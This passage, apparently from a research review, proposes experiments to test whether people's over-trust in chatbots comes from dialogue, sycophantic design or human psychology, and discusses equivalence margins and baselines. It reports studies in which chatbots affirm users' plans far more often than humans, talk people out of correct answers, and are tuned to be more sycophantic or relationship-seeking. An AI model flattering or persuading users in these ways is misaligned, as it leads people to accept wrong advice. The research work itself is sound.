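| Human psychology | People over-trust human advisers and static text just as much, and experience doesn't cure them | People over-trust chatbots far more than equally accurate humans, or learn from experience which answers to doubt |
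| Company incentives | Remedies that work in trials never reach products, or soon disappear from them | Companies keep the remedies for years without legal pressure |

More than one row can be partly true. On training, Blank and colleagues have already shown that reversing the labels in one model's preference data nearly eliminates its sycophancy. Researchers would still need to give both versions of the model to people and count the errors they accept. They would need to count errors like the tenant's thirty days separately, because these should be equally common in both versions.

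Incentives are the hardest to test in a laboratory, because the prediction is about what companies do over several years. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models and compared how sycophantic the replies were. Repeating this every few months would show whether companies that had made their chatbots more candid kept them that way. They also measured demand by giving participants choices that affected whether they got the same chatbot again, which is better evidence than a satisfaction rating. These participants did not want extra sycophancy, but when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three chatbots, most chose the sycophantic one, so the direction of market pressure is still unclear.

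### Counting right answers as well as wrong ones

When a remedy makes people accept fewer wrong answers, they may just have become warier of every answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and two candid versions of it both cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 35%. (All these figures are invented.)

| Version | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) |
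|---|---|---|
| Standard | 810 (90%) | 60 |
| Candid version A | 792 (88%) | 35 |
| Candid version B | 585 (65%) | 35 |

With version B, people lose 225 right answers to avoid 25 wrong ones, but a study that counted only wrong answers would rate the two versions equally.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar with an AI that was right 75% of the time. People accepted 64.6% of the wrong advice with one interface and 56.2% with another, but acceptance of right advice also fell, from 77.4% to 67.8%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model from signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their overall readiness to accept advice.

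Researchers also have to decide when accepting an AI's recommendation counts as reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts only cases in which the human's and the AI's recommendations differ, so that the AI isn't credited with answers people already had. But the tenant had no answer of her own, so a trial also needs questions on which participants start with no opinion.

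For personal advice, which often has no right answer, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, propose defining overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired result. This definition suits much of what people use chatbots for, but good advice sometimes turns out badly, so questions with known answers are better for testing whether over-trust is inherent or a design flaw.

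### A trial with eight versions

The most useful single study would cross three factors: format (dialogue or static text), stance (agreeable or candid), and style (human-like or plain). Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the eight versions. Participants might answer questions about sample leases, with the same planted errors in every version. If dialogue itself causes over-trust, people should accept more errors from the candid, plain chatbot than from the candid, plain text.

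An experiment that compares conversation with static text has to match the two in argument and length. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued against correct answers that participants felt sure of. Participants changed their minds 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with a static hint. But the hint named an answer without giving reasons, so the gap combines the effect of dialogue with the effect of hearing an argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations shifted political opinions 41% to 52% more than a static message did, but the message was only 200 words long.

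The gap between conversation and static text shrinks when the two are better matched. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) compared a conversation against a conspiracy theory with a single AI-written message that addressed the participant's own reasons for believing it. The message achieved about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Much of the apparent effect of dialogue may therefore come from arguments that fit the listener, which a single message can also contain.

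*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) matched its textbook passages to its AI dialogues in length. A stricter method would be to show what the chatbot told one participant, formatted as an article, to another participant who started with the same opinion. The second participant would read the same words without having had the conversation. This would also solve the problem of making static text agree with its reader, which a writer can't do without knowing the reader's opinion.

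It is hard to change how much a chatbot agrees with users without also changing its tone. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, chatbots designed to be more sycophantic scored 2.2 standard deviations higher on uncritical agreement and 1.9 higher on obsequiousness. Researchers could use that scale to check that a chatbot designed to be candid disagreed more without also becoming colder.

Two levels of each factor may also be too few. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Users became most attached at a moderate setting, and the strongest setting put them off. A trial that compared only a plain chatbot with an extremely human-like one could miss a peak between them.

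Parts of this design already exist. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* crossed agreement with a human-like tone. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* crossed human or AI partners with live or static exchanges, but with only 50 people per combination, far too few to detect a small residual effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 35% acceptance, a study needs about 1,400 people in each group if each person sees one wrong answer.

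### A worked example

Suppose such a trial gave these results, which are invented, and that people accepted right answers equally often from every source.

| Source of the advice | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 60% |
| Candid chatbot | 35% |
| Static text | 30% |

People accept the standard chatbot's errors 30 percentage points more often than the same errors in static text. Making the chatbot candid removes 25 of those points, which suggests that design causes most of the gap. The remaining 5 may come from dialogue itself, but another design fault could also explain them. Neither chatbot design nor dialogue explains why people accept 30% of wrong advice even in static text. That may come from human psychology, or from the reasonable habit of believing sources that are usually right.

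### How small an effect counts as none

With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining 5 points would run from about −4 to 14. The difference would not be statistically significant, but this would not show that there is no residual effect, because the data would also be compatible with one of 14 points, nearly half of the original excess.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains how to support a claim that an effect is negligible. Before seeing the data, researchers choose and justify the smallest effect that would matter. They then run an equivalence test, which in its standard form checks whether the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that distance of zero.

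Suppose the researchers had set the margin at 10 points. If the chatbot is wrong in 2% of its answers, a 10-point excess means users accept two extra errors in every 1,000 answers, which may be tolerable for trivia but not for drug doses. With 1,000 people in each group, the 90% interval would run from 1.6 to 8.4 points, inside the margin. The 95% interval would exclude zero, so the residual effect would be real but negligible by the agreed standard. With a 5-point margin, the same effect would not count as negligible.

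*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) reports both possible outcomes of an equivalence test, using a margin of 0.20 points on five-point scales. AI-generated and human-written news differed in credibility by 0.009 points, well within the margin. AI-assisted and AI-generated news differed by 0.154 points in people's willingness to read such news in future, which wasn't a significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish equivalence.

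Researchers have to fix the margin in advance because anyone who has seen an interval ending at 8.4 can decide that 9 points is negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins taken from the data as only "exclusion bounds", which rule out effects of at least that size without establishing equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) deliberately reports the tightest margin its data support and leaves readers to judge it. That is honest, but it would settle this dispute only if both camps had already agreed how much over-trust is too little to matter.

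### Choosing the human adviser

Now suppose the same invented trial included human advisers who were as accurate as the chatbot, and that people accepted 28% of their wrong advice. The candid chatbot's excess over humans would be 7 points, compared with 5 over static text. With 1,000 people in each group again, the 90% interval would run from 3.6 to 10.4. The chatbot would pass the 10-point test against static text but fail it against humans, although candour removes 25 points in both cases. Failing means only that the trial can't rule out an excess of more than 10 points.

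Static text is the right baseline for testing whether dialogue adds anything. A human adviser is a better baseline for testing whether someone like the tenant would be safer asking a letting agent. Neither is automatically the stricter test, since in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study people found false health claims more believable in forum posts than in a chat.

Humans and chatbots with the same accuracy can still differ in other ways. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people ended up agreeing with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human one 65% of the time. The researchers had told both advisers which answers to argue for, but the humans often couldn't explain them. When arguing for a correct answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that coached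 human experts could match an AI once researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared AI and human advisers in live conversations because they considered Reddit, where arguing is the norm, a poor baseline for sycophancy. Participants discussed how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. AI advisers affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations and human advisers in 47%. Participants also rated the AI as considerably more trustworthy, but the average donation did not differ significantly between those who had AI advice, human advice or none. The experiment can't measure over-trust, because there is no correct amount to donate, but it shows why trust ratings can't replace measuring what people do.

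The human advisers wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, and only 64% of the people they advised believed their adviser was human. A better trial would include a second group of human advisers who passed on the chatbot's words as their own. If people accepted as many errors from them as from the chatbot, the cause would be the chatbot's words rather than the fact that it is a machine.

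### Trials that last for months

If human psychology makes over-trust permanent, it should survive long experience of a chatbot's mistakes. But users can learn from that experience only if they find out about the mistakes. In the experiment with static hints, the AI advised each participant on four questions before the final one. It was right on all four for some participants and wrong on all four for the others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many participants then gave up a confident, correct answer to the final question because the AI argued against it in conversation.

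| The AI's earlier advice | Participants who learned the correct answers | Participants who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who learned the answers relied much less on the bad adviser, while those who weren't told the answers relied on both advisers about equally (38% versus 48%, not a significant difference). A long trial should therefore vary feedback too. If over-trust persisted for months without feedback, a product that showed users its past mistakes might still fix it. If it persisted despite prompt, reliable feedback, that would be much stronger evidence for a psychological limit. In an earlier experiment, the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded 61% of people on questions they felt unsure about, even with feedback.

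All of this took place in one session, with no reward for accuracy. Longer studies have mostly been small and focused on attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier ones that followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks and two groups totalling 149 people for five weeks. Attachment and trust in answers need separate measures. In the steering trials, the relationship-seeking chatbot became less appealing with repeated use, but separating from it became more distressing.

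A long trial could also improve the evidence on co-construction, because the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed can't rule out hidden causes such as lack of sleep. If researchers randomly assigned people to a candid or an agreeable chatbot, both groups would have about the same share of sleep-deprived users, so a difference in how beliefs grew would have to come from the chatbot. For ethical reasons, the beliefs would have to be harmless, such as a theory about a number puzzle, and the chatbot would need to remember earlier sessions.

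### Measuring beliefs around a product release

Companies often release changes to some users before others, which gives researchers a ready-made comparison group. The French AI company Mistral moved users to a new version of its chatbot in phases from September 14, 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) was questioning the chatbot daily when the study's account was moved. The chatbot's comments became about three times as long and its stated confidence fell by more than a quarter, although the most visible interface change was a renamed option.

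If a company chose at random the order in which users received a change, researchers could survey users before and after it and compare them with users still waiting. The surveys would have to ask about beliefs directly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records show little of users' private beliefs and later decisions. For example, users could estimate how likely each of twenty sample answers is to be right.

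Researchers would also need to measure the chatbot's accuracy at each stage. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85% while users continue to believe it is 90%, over-trust halves even though users' trust hasn't changed. Only a release that changed the chatbot's manner but not its accuracy would show clearly whether manner affects trust.

### What a failed remedy can prove

Proving that over-trust is fixable takes less evidence than proving that it is inherent. A single chatbot can show that it is fixable for the users and tasks tested, if it reduces over-trust to the agreed level without making people reject more correct answers. If the chatbot fails, researchers learn only that one remedy didn't work. To prove that over-trust is inherent, they would have to rule out every possible design, including those nobody has invented.

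A null result may not rule out the remedy tested. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of their conversations at a time, and they state that most of these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. They could easily have missed a feature responsible for a quarter of the effect.

Repeated failures can still make the inherent view more credible, especially if they follow a pattern. If ten very different candid chatbots from several companies all levelled off about 5 points above static text, a shared cause would become likely. The case would be stronger if a theory had predicted that level beforehand. Brosnahan and Lipińska's theory doesn't yet predict the size of the residual effect, so almost any size would fit it.

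The two sides could also disagree about what counts as a fix. If the only fix that worked was turning the chatbot into a search box, people who blame dialogue could say they had been right, and people who blame design could say the product had been fixed. To prevent that dispute, both sides would have to agree before the trial on how much conversation the fixed chatbot must still offer.
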